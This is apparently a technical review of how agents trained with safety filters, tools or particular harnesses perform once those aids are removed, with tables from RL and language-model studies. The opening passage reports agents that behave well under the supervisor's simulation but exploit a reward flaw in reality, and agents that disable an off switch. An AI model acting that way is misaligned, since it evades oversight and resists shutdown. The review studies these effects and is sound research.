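An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning does much worse because it attributes the loss of 3 to "abort", the action the agent carried out, rather than to the attempt to exploit the flaw. Its estimate for exploiting the flaw in reality stays high because it is based on the few times the exploit went through. Empirical Sarsa leads the agent to a place without supervision. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois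 and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable because its behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

However, ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it, while the Empirical Sarsa and evolution-strategy agents avoided it. But in a test with an off switch, only the Empirical Sarsa and evolution-strategy agents disabled the switch.

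A developer can change this behaviour by choosing which action to record for training. If the record contains the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the randomness becomes part of how the environment works, and even Q-learning accounts for it. Similarly, recording the actions an agent proposes to a safety filter trains a policy for acting with the filter, while recording the actions actually executed can, in principle, train one for acting without it.

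The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cover algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, not neural networks, and they require the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly. An effective filter violates this requirement because the agent never carries out the unsafe actions and so never corrects its estimates for them. The proofs therefore do not guarantee that a Q-learning agent trained behind such a filter will be safe without it.

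### Snakes trained with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compares agents trained with and without a safety filter, each tested with the filter on and off. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making its opponent crash. At each crossing, the filter, called a shield, calculated the risk of a collision in each corridor over the next few moves and blocked the corridors that were too risky.

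The agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close. One agent trained without a shield and another with a shield that blocked any move with a collision risk above 1%. Two more trained with "informed" shields, which also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked action. One of these shields used the same 1% limit, and the other used a 50% limit.

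After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield. The last two columns are calculated from the wins.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Removal drop | Dependence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | – | – |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 | 208 | 172 |
| 1% shield with penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 | 94 |
| 50% shield with penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 | 129 |

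With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won most often, and its average reward (78.1) was twice that of the agent trained with the plain shield (39.1). Könighofer and colleagues also tested the agents without a shield at regular intervals during training, and the agent trained without one learned to avoid collisions best. The control agents had mastered the game, unlike the never-masked agents on Huang and Ontañón's larger maps, so this comparison is much more informative about dependence.

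Like a mask, the plain shield gives the agent no learning signal about the actions it blocks. The penalty was meant to supply that signal, but even with the strict shield it removed less than half of the loss caused by dependence. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty fell short because it applies to actions that could lead to a collision later, rather than to the move that causes it, which makes the danger harder to learn. The size of the penalty may also have misled the agent, since a blocked move with a 2% risk of collision was penalized as heavily as losing the game.

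In a separate experiment, the agent earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. The penalty from a strict shield clearly reduced collisions when the shield was switched off, although the agent trained without a shield still had fewer. The penalty from the 50% shield did not help, probably because it seldom applied.

Testing one trained agent over a thousand games measures its performance quite precisely, but doesn't show how much another training run would differ. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per condition, and found that agents came to depend on the filter in some runs and not in others. The table shows success rates for agents trained with PPO, a common on-policy method, and one type of simplex filter. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

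| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents probably did not need the filter because their ordinary reward already favoured staying upright, far from the limit the filter enforced. In docking, the agent earned reward for approaching the other spacecraft, while the filter limited its speed. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules, were consistently among the best when run without a filter. In two-dimensional docking, they did well both with and without it.

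### How large a penalty removes dependence

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig varied the penalty's strength in *Safety Filtering While Training*. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken the rules. The reward for training was

r − α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

where r is the reward for staying near the path, and α is the weight of the penalty. A large correction therefore costs more than a small one, unlike the fixed penalty in the snake game. The table shows the total tracking reward, out of a maximum of 250, with no penalties subtracted.

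| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With a small penalty, the drone's tracking was almost useless without the filter. At a penalty weight of 10, it was on average as good without the filter as with it, and the measured dependence on the filter fell from 210.9 to 11.4 points. Results without the filter still varied widely at that weight, with a standard deviation of 50 points. With the filter on, performance at that weight was only 3.4 points below the best setting.

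But the tracking reward doesn't measure safety. Every version of the drone broke the safety limits when the filter was off, though versions trained with heavier penalties had fewer violations. A developer who looked only at the equal scores at α = 10 could wrongly conclude that the filter was no longer necessary.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious to do its task. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which trains with a filter and penalises both interventions and movement towards obstacles. In their hardest setting, CBF-RL reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 98.3% to 44.0%, but it also reduced the share of robots that reached their goals from 100% to 11.4%. Every route through a crowded arena passes close to something, and the robots reached almost no goals even with the filter on.

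### A racing car that did not need its supervisor

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022), the agent drove safely after its safety filter was switched off. The agent used distance measurements from a laser scanner to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car at a constant speed. The filter, called a supervisor, predicted where each steering action would take the car. If the next position would leave no safe way to continue, the supervisor steered the car towards the centre of the track instead.

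In simulation, one group of agents trained with the supervisor for 6,000 steps, and an ordinary group trained without it for 40,000 steps. Both groups were then tested without the supervisor. On a track modelled on Monaco, the agents trained with the supervisor completed 95% of their laps and the ordinary agents 70%, so by this measure the training did not make them dependent on it. The agents trained with the supervisor also had higher success rates and faster laps across the four tracks.

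Evans and colleagues then trained an agent on a real car, starting from random weights. Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, and the whole process lasted around ten minutes. With the supervisor off, this agent completed a lap in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 seconds for an agent trained in simulation and transferred to the car. It also drove faster than the transferred agent on a track that neither had seen. The comparison with the transferred agent is weaker evidence about the effect of supervision, because that agent also had to adjust to differences between the simulator and the real car.

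The reward probably explains much of the difference from the snakes and the drone. Evans and colleagues gave the agent a penalty of 1 for each intervention and no other reward, so its only task was to avoid interventions. The snakes and the drone, by contrast, had task rewards that conflicted with the filter, because a snake could win more games by taking risks and the drone could track its path better by leaving the permitted area.

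Evans and colleagues also changed the training so that the algorithm treated an intervention as the end of an episode, even though the car drove on. An unsafe proposal therefore led to a loss of 1, and later rewards could not make it look harmless. In the drone experiment, the episode continued after a correction, so the agent could still earn reward after an unsafe proposal.

The task was also easier to learn safely. An untrained agent swerved from side to side and constantly triggered the supervisor, so it got plenty of experience near the edge. Once it could keep to the middle of the track at a constant speed, it seldom needed to know what to do in a more dangerous position. A snake, by contrast, faces an opponent that can create danger even when the snake plays carefully.

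These explanations fit the other results, including the drone's better performance with a heavier penalty and the pendulum agents' independence. However, no study varied the reward, the end of the episode and the difficulty of the task separately. The ordinary racing agents also had a different reward, for progress and completed laps, so the supervised agents' better results may come from their simpler reward as well as from the supervisor.

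### The case for leaving the filter on

Many filter researchers regard dependence as a reason to keep the filter, and Könighofer and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own results. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that a filter's guarantee covers only the filtered actions, so the policy does not inherit it. The main objection to permanent filtering has been that it might limit the agent's performance on its task.

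Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They consider all the states from which some policy could keep the agent safe forever. In these states, a perfect filter φ has two properties:

1. It turns every unsafe action into a safe one.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter φ as part of the environment. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the environment responds to φ(s, a), and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). The best policy in this filtered environment, used with the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. The first property guarantees that whatever the agent carries out is safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The second guarantees that every safe policy is still available and earns the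 same reward as before, so the best filtered policy cannot earn less. A policy within ε of the best filtered reward is therefore also within ε of the best safe reward.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, every training episode starts in a safe state, the environment's rules do not change over time, and rewards have a limit. It also assumes a learning algorithm that would reach the best policy in an ordinary environment. Most importantly, it assumes that the same filter stays in place after training. The result applies to performance after training has converged and does not cover how long convergence takes.

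The theorem does not limit how much a policy can depend on the filter. In the filtered environment, a policy that outputs a command to brake before a wall and one that outputs a command to accelerate into it are equally good if the filter makes both brake. Training can therefore reach the best possible performance with either policy, although the second would crash at once without the filter. Oh and colleagues' result is compatible with the drone that scored 212.6 with its filter and 11.2 without it.

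Real filters are also imperfect. Exact methods for calculating the safe region become impractical above about six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues' test environments had more than 40, so they used neural networks to approximate the region. They trained a simulated car to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated the car's path several steps ahead and checked that it could still stop. It allowed no safety violations over five seeds. A faster filter that used a network's estimate directly allowed some, though fewer than standard methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter received at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

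### Robots that learn to work with their filter

If the filter stays on after training, training with it also lets the policy adapt to its corrections. In the drone experiment, drones trained without a filter or penalty scored 222.1 on their own, but 200.2 when a filter was added afterwards. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy and a filter together, reports a similar effect. When its policy did not train on the filtered outcomes, it scored lower on the task and was slightly less safe.

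*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters in games between four-legged robots. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a safety filter against an opponent that tries to force the robot into failure. It then trains the playing policy with the filter on, and keeps the filter on during games.

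Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and play together without a filter. They also added the S2C filter to those four methods after training. The table shows results for the standard game and for a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Method | Wins, standard game | Safe games, standard game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
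|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

In the standard game, the late filter made all four comparison methods safer, but it changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points and left them far behind S2C. In the attack-and-defence game, it reduced the win rates of three of the four. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. S2C policies had learned tactics, including feints and sudden turns, that needed fewer corrections.

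The S2C robot also played against a person, attacking in ten trials and defending in ten. It reached the target line in seven attacks and held the person off in seven defences. The best comparison method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, a difference too small to mean much with so few trials. Even with its filter, S2C committed safety violations in two attacks and one defence.

Wu and colleagues extend the optimality proof to such games. With perfect filters, once both players reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. The proof requires both players to act safely and does not cover errors in the filter or the policy.

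The S2C policies were not tested without their filter, so their removal drop and dependence cost are unknown. Adapting to the filter made the robots better players, but it may also have made them more dependent on it. A developer who keeps the filter must therefore make sure it is always available. Even a working filter can fail to act in time. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee a maximum calculation time for their shield, and recommend it only where the agent can wait for the result.

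## Language models trained with tools or external knowledge

A code interpreter or search engine does part of a language model's work, whereas a safety filter corrects an agent's actions. A model trained with a calculator may become worse at arithmetic on its own, but it may also learn more from each problem because it solves more of them.

### How a model learns to use a tool

In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as a short Python program or a search query. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and continues, perhaps with more requests, until it gives an answer.

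Developers often start by fine-tuning the model on recorded runs, so that it learns the format. They then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times and earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common method, converts these rewards into an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

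If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely, including any tool calls that didn't help.

Training with tools can lead a model to call them even for simple tasks, a habit that Fang and Sun (2026) call cognitive offloading in *AdaTIR*. A model with this habit may still be able to do the tasks without tools, so the habit and the loss of ability need separate tests.

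The habit could plausibly lead to a loss of ability. If the interpreter always does the arithmetic, training puts little pressure on the model to stay good at it, just as an action mask removes the pressure on an agent to learn which actions are invalid. But a tool can also provide a learning signal that would otherwise be missing. When all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If two attempts succeed because of the interpreter, training reinforces the planning that led to them as well as the tool use, and some of that planning may be useful without the interpreter.

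### Solutions that text alone cannot reach

Some of the abilities a model loses when its tool is removed were never possible without the tool. Lin and Xu (2025) give two arguments for this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*.

Their first argument is a proof about the solutions a model can produce with at least some small probability ε. Suppose a solution requires the value of a function H whose outputs are random strings of m bits, and the only way to learn an output is to ask for it. A model with access to H asks and gets the right string. The same model without access has to guess, so

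probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2^(−m)

With 20 bits, the solution becomes about a million times less likely. For a large enough m, its probability falls below any chosen ε, but the model with the tool still produces it regularly. The model with the tool can also write every text-only solution, so its set of reachable solutions is strictly larger.

Real functions are rarely such black boxes, and a model could in principle work through a program's steps in words. Lin and Xu's second argument is that this text can become too long. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but the text needed to describe each check grows in proportion to how many numbers there are. For any limit on answer length, some problem is too large to work through in words but still has a short program.

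This argument compares ways of carrying out the same method. A model without an interpreter may still reach the answer by a different method, such as a formula that replaces a long sum. The proofs therefore show that the limits of text can cause part of the drop in performance when the interpreter is removed, but not how large that part is in a given experiment.

It can account for almost the whole drop. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The model receives the terms already found and 32 rows of data, and has to cancel the effect of the known terms to identify the next one. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts for two leading models of 2026.

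| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Removing the interpreter lowers performance at 255 terms by more than 90 percentage points. Koplow and colleagues compared each model only with itself, with and without the interpreter. They did not test a model trained without one, and nothing suggests that such a model would have managed the calculation.

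Koplow and colleagues also removed the interpreter in the middle of the task. Two smaller models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, first found a term by running code. The researchers then switched off code execution but left the successful program and its output in view. On the next term, the models scored 0.2% and 0.4%, no better than chance, and three opportunities to revise their answers did not help.

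### Worse reasoning while the tool is present

Having a tool available can also change how a model reasons. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven commercial models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. For instance, a model with a Python interpreter might look for the minimum of an expression by trying many values and reporting the smallest result, whereas without the interpreter it would derive the answer. The paper calls this tool-induced myopia.

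| Average over seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution left out | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Preferred by a judge model in paired comparisons | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-by-step correctness score | 76.7 | 71.1 |

The measures of reasoning cover only problems that the models answered correctly. They got worse as the number of tool calls rose, although harder problems may need more calls. The average differences are small, and the judge preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for two of the seven models. Counting omitted steps also penalises a valid solution that uses different steps from the reference.

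These figures compare the same models under two test conditions, so they again fill two cells and cannot show that training with a tool weakened anything. The models produced better derivations without the interpreter. The risk lies in further training, because a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a numerical search as for a derivation, and so does nothing to preserve the habit of deriving.

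### When tool demonstrations damaged unaided reasoning

Clear evidence of harm comes from fine-tuning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 4-billion-weight model that was already good at mathematics in plain text and fine-tuned it on runs in which a larger model solved problems with many short pieces of code. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are calculated from the scores, with the starting model as the control.

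| Training | With interpreter | Without interpreter | Removal drop | Dependence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.3% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Tool demonstrations only | 53.5% | 34.1% | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Tool and text-only demonstrations | 53.0% | 49.0% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Full method, including RL | 71.3% | 58.5% | 12.8 | −4.2 |

After training on tool demonstrations alone, the model lost more than a third of its accuracy without the interpreter. It still wrote programs, then made up their outputs and reasoned from them. In 44% of its attempts, it ran out of space before reaching an answer. Adding text-only demonstrations to the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy with the interpreter.

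Some of this loss may have little to do with tools. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to conversation, then tests how often a judge prefers the model's conversational answers to GPT-4's. One Llama model scored 41.6% before training on a number puzzle, 0.0% after fine-tuning on it, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on it. Fine-tuning trains a model to produce text it would not have written, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of its own attempts. Tool demonstrations could therefore cause ordinary forgetting as well as dependence on the tool. The made-up program outputs suggest that dependence was at least part of the problem, but separating the two would require a control model fine-tuned on an equal number of text-only demonstrations.

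The full method ended with reinforcement learning on very hard problems, with rewards only for correct answers. Without the interpreter, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.2% to 61.7% for the 4-billion-weight model and from 67.1% to 72.8% for a 30-billion-weight model. All four cells have a number, but the control is the model before training, so the results rule out only a net loss in average accuracy without the interpreter.

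In the starting model's row, offering the interpreter lowered accuracy by 4 points even though the model made only 0.07 calls per problem. The larger model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0% with practically no calls. Offering a tool can evidently lower a model's accuracy even when the model hardly uses it, so the score of a model trained without the tool and tested with it may understate how much the tool could help.

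### Reinforcement learning that discourages needless calls

*Knowing When to Ask* uses a training method called CARL, which is meant to reward only the tool calls that help. CARL divides each run into segments, such as writing a request, summarising the tool's output and giving the answer. A second component, the critic, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each segment boundary, and each segment's credit is the change in that estimate over that segment.

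Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3 at the start and 0.7 after a search. The model then writes a summary that omits a useful fact, and the estimate falls to 0.5, but the final answer is correct and counts as 1. The search gets +0.4 credit, the summary −0.2 and the answer +0.5. These add up to 0.7, the outcome minus the first estimate. A search for something the model already knows barely changes the estimate, so it gets almost no credit.

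On questions the starting model could answer from memory, the larger CARL model called a tool 38.6% of the time and answered 87.0% correctly. A model trained with Search-R1, a method that rewards only the final answer, called a tool 82.6% of the time and answered 77.2% correctly.

As the first section described, the CARL models also matched their starting versions on school mathematics without tools. Their scores on a broad test of knowledge barely changed, going from 74.2 to 74.3 for the larger model and from 65.8 to 65.5 for the smaller. But there was little for the tools to take over in school mathematics, because the larger starting model failed all five unaided attempts on only 3% of the problems, and the smaller on 8%. On the hardest search questions those figures were 93% and 96%, and the no-tool benchmarks did not include questions of that kind.

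A further test forced the models to call the tool on 200 questions that their starting versions could answer from memory, then replaced the tool's results with useless ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Tool output | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Working search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
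| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The losses ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, so the models mostly relied on what they already knew. *Knowing When to Ask* attributes this to the negative credit for copying unhelpful output. But the paper doesn't report the same test for the starting models or for Search-R1, and they might have done as well. Irrelevant or garbled text is also easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong answer.

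Fang and Sun discourage calls with a penalty that depends on the problem's difficulty. Their method, AdaTIR, has the model attempt each problem 16 times and takes the share of wrong answers as the difficulty. When this is below 0.8, a correct attempt loses some credit for each tool call. The penalty is proportional to

sin(π/2 × number of calls / 4)

which gives 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two and 1 for the maximum of four. Wrong attempts get no such penalty, and neither do attempts at the hardest problems, where the model may need the tool.

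Subtracting the penalty for tool calls directly from the reward discourages some correct solutions to easy problems. If all 16 attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of their number of calls, so the GRPO formula gives a negative advantage to attempts with more calls than average, and training makes them less likely. AdaTIR avoids most of this by calculating separate advantages for correctness and for using fewer calls, and limiting the size of the second. In an experiment with a smaller model, training eventually collapsed when the penalty was subtracted directly, but stayed stable with the limited advantage.

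Fang and Sun then varied the number of calls allowed in the test from four to zero. With four calls, AdaTIR beat ordinary GRPO training on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 2.9 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 3.3 points for a 7-billion-weight model. With no calls, the lead reached 4.8 points. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.02 calls per problem after AdaTIR training, compared with 0.83 after ordinary training, and was slightly more accurate.

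Both kinds of model were trained with the interpreter and tested with and without it, but there was no control trained without it. The results suggest that the penalty preserved or built more unaided ability than ordinary tool training did. The evidence is modest because the competition has only 30 problems, so the 4.8-point difference, averaged over 16 attempts, amounts to between one and two problems. The zero-call test also kept the instructions for using the tool. A model that asked for the interpreter was told that its budget had run out, so part of the ordinary model's deficit may come from wasted requests.

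### Turning a visual tool into a skill

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a better control. Starting from the same model for answering questions about images, they ran reinforcement learning with and without visual tools, using the same data and four runs for each condition. The model trained with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak, 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined while the other kept improving.

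Cui and colleagues found that during training, the removal drop of the model with tools (its score with tools minus its score without them) peaked at 0.064 at step 125 and later shrank to 0.036. Because the score with tools was still rising when the drop began to shrink, they infer that accuracy without tools was catching up. That inference is no longer safe once the score with tools starts to fall.

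To see what the model had taken over from its tools, they defined an internalisation rate. It covers "repairable" questions, which the original model got wrong by itself but right when it saw the tool's output. The rate is the fraction of these that

- the model trained without tools still gets wrong, and
- the model trained with tools gets right with its tools removed.

The rate rose to about 0.19 near step 163 and then fell to 0.14. So the model learned to do some of what the tools had done for it, but it lost part of that skill because the reward included no incentive to keep it.

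The internalisation rate counts the questions a model gains from tool training but not the ones it loses. Suppose there are 100 repairable questions, and the tool-trained model, working without its tool, solves 14 that the control misses but misses 20 that the control solves. Its internalisation rate is 0.14, yet it is 6 points worse than the control at working alone. A model can therefore have both a positive internalisation rate and a positive dependence cost. Similar gains and losses may have offset each other with Ma and colleagues' zoom tool, for which the dependence cost was close to zero.

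A model's ability to learn a tool's job depends on the information in its input. Image models usually shrink a picture before processing it, while a zoom tool works on the original. Cui and colleagues reran the tools on the shrunken pictures. If the output still corrected the answer, the information had been available to the model and the tool had only processed it. On the other questions, the tool had supplied details lost in the shrinking, and the internalisation rate stayed at about 0.02, roughly the level of noise. When the model received those pictures at a higher resolution, it learned nearly as much from them as from the rest.

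The Tool-to-Self training method deliberately teaches a model to predict a tool's output and reason from that prediction. It first fine-tunes the model on repairable questions and trains it to predict what the tool will return. Then, during reinforcement learning, the chance that a tool request goes through falls steadily from one to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When a request does not go through, the model has to write the output it expects and continue from there. The real tool still runs, but its output is hidden from the model, which earns extra reward if its prediction matches. A copy of the model that can see the real output also serves as a teacher for the steps that follow the prediction.

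| Training | Average score without tools | Internalisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| RL without tools | 70.8 | – |
| Tool-to-Self | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| No practice at predicting outputs before RL | 71.5 | 0.18 |
| Tools cut off abruptly at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| A charge for each tool call instead of gradual withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 |

Tested without tools, the Tool-to-Self model scored 3.5 points above the model trained without them, a dependence cost of −3.5. Both started from the same fine-tuned model, but the comparison isn't quite even because only the Tool-to-Self model kept receiving information from the tools. The method is designed to provide that information, and the result shows that training with a tool can leave a model better at working without it. Adding a penalty for calls, similar to the penalties on tool use described above, achieved much less here because it discourages calls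 without teaching the model what the tool would have returned.

### Knowledge kept outside the weights

A search engine mostly supplies information that the model doesn't have, so removing it should lower accuracy a lot, but models already know the answers to many questions in search benchmarks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all the tools from current search agents and gave them four attempts at each question on four such benchmarks. The share they answered correctly at least once ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. A score measured with the tool available can't show whether an agent relied on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two agents with identical accuracy, one of which searched and read the results while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory.

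Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaSearch* one of the few comparisons that can distinguish reliance on search from lost knowledge. They tested a Search-R1 model with search and then with an instruction to answer from its own knowledge. They compared it with a model trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning without search.

| Correct answers | Tested with search | Tested without search |
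|---|---|---|
| Trained with search | 39.4% | 27.6% |
| Trained without search | – | 27.6% |

The Search-R1 model has a removal drop of 11.8 points and a dependence cost of zero. It was still an extreme case of offloading, since it searched for every question, including the 27.6% it could answer alone. It kept its knowledge overall, although two models with equal average scores may remember different facts. To correct the excessive searching, Lin and colleagues train the same model on each question both with and without search, then train it to decide which it needs.

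The knowledge probably survived because the model had learned its facts in pretraining, before it had a search engine. Reinforcement learning with search reduced the model's need to recall those facts but put little pressure on it to forget them. A model trained with a document store from the beginning might never learn them. RETRO, a 2022 design, builds retrieval into the network itself. Lin and colleagues note that this requires developers to modify and retrain the model. In such a system, the document store can affect what the model learns in its weights as well as how it behaves afterwards.

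Depending on a database would be an advantage for some purposes. If a model learns from the start to look facts up in a database, its owner could correct or delete a fact by editing one entry, provided the weights hold no second copy. A test that removes the database would need to measure factual accuracy separately from grammar and reasoning. A large drop in factual accuracy would show that the design had worked as intended, but it would be a failure if the model also became much worse at reasoning about a supplied passage.

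The opposite design moves external knowledge into the weights. Models that use many tools normally need each tool's documentation in the prompt. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gave every tool its own token and trained a model to produce the token from the documentation and the documentation from the token. Without any documentation in the prompt, the model wrote exactly the right calls for 74.1% of requests in one test set and 57.2% in another set labelled unseen. The best systems that looked up the documentation scored 62.7% and 51.7%. The systems were trained differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. The model also still needs the tools themselves, and a change to a tool's name or format would make the memorised documentation out of date.

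## Agents trained in one harness and run in another

Tools are only one part of the harness around a language-model agent. Developers revise their harnesses often, and users run the same model in many of them. An agent trained in a single harness may have learned how to solve tasks, how to operate that harness, or both.

### What an agent can fit itself to

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide a harness into five parts and build three versions of each. The table shows the standard version of each part and one of its two alternatives.

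| Part | Standard version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions about the agent's role and rules | The same requirements inside a story |
| Tool interface | Descriptive names, such as execute_bash | Meaningless names, plus decoy tools that do nothing |
| Observations | The tool's raw output | The output surrounded by details such as exit code and duration |
| History | Everything so far | The last three turns, with a summary of the rest in a separate file |
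| Workflow | No set procedure | A plan first, then a progress check every three steps |

The alternatives leave the task and the working tools' functions unchanged, so a perfectly flexible agent would do about equally well with most of them. (A shorter history does remove some information.)

KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways in which a coding model can overfit to a harness, but gives no figures for them. If the format for tool calls changes, a model used to the old format makes more calls that the software cannot read. A model used to seeing the history in one order behaves worse when that order changes. If the training harness always prompted the model to reflect and told it when to stop, the model may fail to plan in a harness that does neither.

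The tool format is the easiest of these to see. In an experiment by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, an agent in a simulated house goes to a drawer by writing

Go(receptacle="drawer 1")

or, in a second version of the harness,

ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")

Both calls have the same effect, but each version of the harness rejects the other's format. The prompt describes the format in use, so the agent always has the information it needs to write a valid call.

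### A rich harness added after training

Kim and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The agent has 13 tools and at most 50 turns. They built three harnesses:

- The plain harness describes each tool in one line and reports only the agent's location and what it observes.
- The middle harness also lists, at every step, the tools that would work at that moment.
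- The rich harness keeps that list, explains the tools fully (for example, that a drawer must be open before the agent can take something from it), and reminds the agent what it is carrying.

The list of working tools contains similar information to an action mask, but the agent can ignore it. The simulator provides this list. Outside a simulator, a developer might need expert knowledge or a lot of exploration to produce one.

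Kim and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, on 3,553 tasks and tested them on 274 others. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. One set of agents learned with GRPO, the method described in the previous section, and another with GiGPO, which also credits individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same situation. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved.

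| Model and method | Plain harness throughout | Plain in training, rich in test | Rich harness throughout | Shortfall from adding it late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, GRPO | 56.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 billion, GiGPO | 65.6 | 67.6 | 82.1 | 14.5 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.4 | 77.9 | 22.5 |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 81.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 4.7 |

Each score is an average over three random seeds. The untrained models also have three seeds each, so the seeds probably vary the agent's choices during the test and not the training. If so, the averages are little evidence of how much the scores would change if the models were trained again.

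Adding the rich harness after training with the plain one changed the scores by between −0.2 and 3.6 points. Before training, adding it had raised the larger model's score from 7.4% to 29.0%. The trained agents might have learned to ignore everything the plain harness did not provide, or they might have missed something in training that better instructions could not supply later.

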